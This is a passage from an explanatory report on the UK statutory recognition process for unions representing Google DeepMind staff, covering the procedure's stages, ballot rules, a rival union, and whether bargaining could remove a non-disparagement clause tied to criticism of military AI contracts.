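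These accounts differ less than they seem to. Chadfield accepts that meetings took place but complains that the people Google sent could not or would not deal with the substance. Companies normally send human resources staff to talks about pay and holidays, but such staff are a poor choice for talks about whether to sell AI to the Pentagon. The two sides may never have agreed which kind of talks they were having.

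The application would cover roughly 1,000 people in product-focused roles, according to WIRED. It is unclear whether "product-focused" includes research scientists, some of whom would have the most to tell the public about AI risks. The committee can decide who is included if the unions and Google cannot agree.

The procedure has four main stages:

1. A panel of three has ten working days to decide whether to accept the application. At least 10% of the proposed group must already belong to the unions, which would be about 100 people out of 1,000.
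2. If Google disputes who belongs in the group, the two sides have 20 working days to agree. The panel then has another ten to decide for them. It must put effective management of the company ahead of other considerations, such as where people work.
3. If most of the group are union members, the committee can usually grant recognition without a ballot. Otherwise it gives ten working days' notice that it will arrange one, and then appoints an independent person, who has 20 working days to hold it.
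4. The unions win if most of the people who vote support them. They and Google must then agree on a method of bargaining, or the committee will impose one.

The panel can extend most of these deadlines. The first would have fallen on about 26 November, but no ruling was publicly known by 6 December. If every stage took its full standard time without extension, voting would finish around the end of February 2027. That fits the organisers' expectation, reported by WIRED, of a ballot "in the coming months". Steinhorn's reference to an "upcoming union election" makes the ballot sound more certain than it was, since the committee was not known to have accepted the application.

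The unions could win on a low turnout because they need only a majority of the votes cast. If 300 people out of 1,000 voted, 151 yes votes would be enough. Before the Employment Rights Act 2025 changed the rules, the unions would also have needed yes votes from 40% of the whole group, or 400 people. The organisers hope that more than half of the workforce will vote, which would make it harder for Google to dismiss a win as the view of a few activists. If the unions lost, they could not apply again for substantially the same group for three years.

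A second union, Prospect, could complicate the existing application. On 2 November, Google agreed to let Prospect recruit at its British offices, including King's Cross in London, after a new law gave unions a right to enter workplaces, according to *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026). If Prospect applied for an overlapping group and both sides had enough members, the committee would have to reject both applications. If Google voluntarily recognised Prospect for even one of the same workers before the committee accepted the existing application, that would normally block the application. Neither Google nor Prospect has shown any sign of intending either step, but Prospect's recruitment could still divide support.

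The procedure suits people who are afraid of their employer, because they can support the union without Google finding out. Google must give the committee a list of the workers in the group, and the unions may have to supply a list of their members, but the committee doesn't show Google who has joined. The ballot is also secret. By contrast, Google could identify anyone who criticised the clause on its internal platform.

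### Could a union remove the clause?

The application is mainly about military work. WIRED reported that the union drive began in February 2025, after Google's parent company dropped its pledge on weapons, and that the organisers intend to demand that Google withdraw from its agreements with the American and Israeli militaries. On the day of the application, they told all British staff by email that they wanted "a say in how AI is developed and deployed". Bot Mutiny's summary of WIRED's report does not mention the non-disparagement clause.

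Steinhorn connects the two disputes. Liguori took part in the union effort before she resigned, and employees told Steinhorn that management had been "timid" towards the organisers since Liguori went public. The employees, who want the campaign to succeed, thought the bad publicity might have made Google more willing to make concessions. Steinhorn does not report that they have made removing the clause a formal demand.

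Even if the unions win, Google could refuse to discuss the clause. The committee can order a company to bargain over pay, hours and holidays, but other subjects need the company's agreement. According to the employees Steinhorn interviewed, DeepMind already uses this limit to argue that staff cannot use a union to negotiate over which contracts or technologies they work on.

The legal argument seems sound as far as compulsory bargaining goes. In Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026), a DeepMind spokesperson described the unions' original request as one to bargain on "pay, hours and holiday". Unite the Union's *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK* lists the same three subjects. The unions' formal claim is therefore much narrower than what the organisers want, and staff who vote for recognition hoping to end the Pentagon agreement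 may be disappointed.

The unions would have to use pressure to get the rest. Steinhorn's interviewees argue that DeepMind cannot easily replace its London researchers and worries about losing them. Liguori suggested that AI companies "cannot afford strikes", but she did not think one was close. A strike by the people who maintain Google's Gemini models could be expensive, but Google also has engineers in California, and highly paid researchers might prefer to change jobs than to strike.

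The clause would be a more promising subject for that pressure than the military contracts. British law protects a union that calls a strike only if the dispute is mainly about certain employment matters. These include terms of people's contracts, such as the clause, but not a company's choice of customers. Google would also lose very little by removing the clause, while leaving the Pentagon agreement could lose it revenue and political goodwill. Google might even offer to remove the clause to try to calm the wider dispute.

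The union process could give campaigners some protection before any agreement is reached. Once the committee accepts an application, Google may not threaten or punish workers to influence the result. If Google threatened to sue an employee under the non-disparagement clause over a leaflet criticising its military work, the unions could complain to the committee. They would have a reasonable case if Google made the threat to affect the vote, but the rule would not protect an employee who criticised Google for some other purpose.

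People who have already left would gain the least, because they cannot vote and the unions would be bargaining for current staff. Google could agree to release former employees from the non-disparagement clauses as part of a wider settlement, but the committee could not make it discuss such a settlement.
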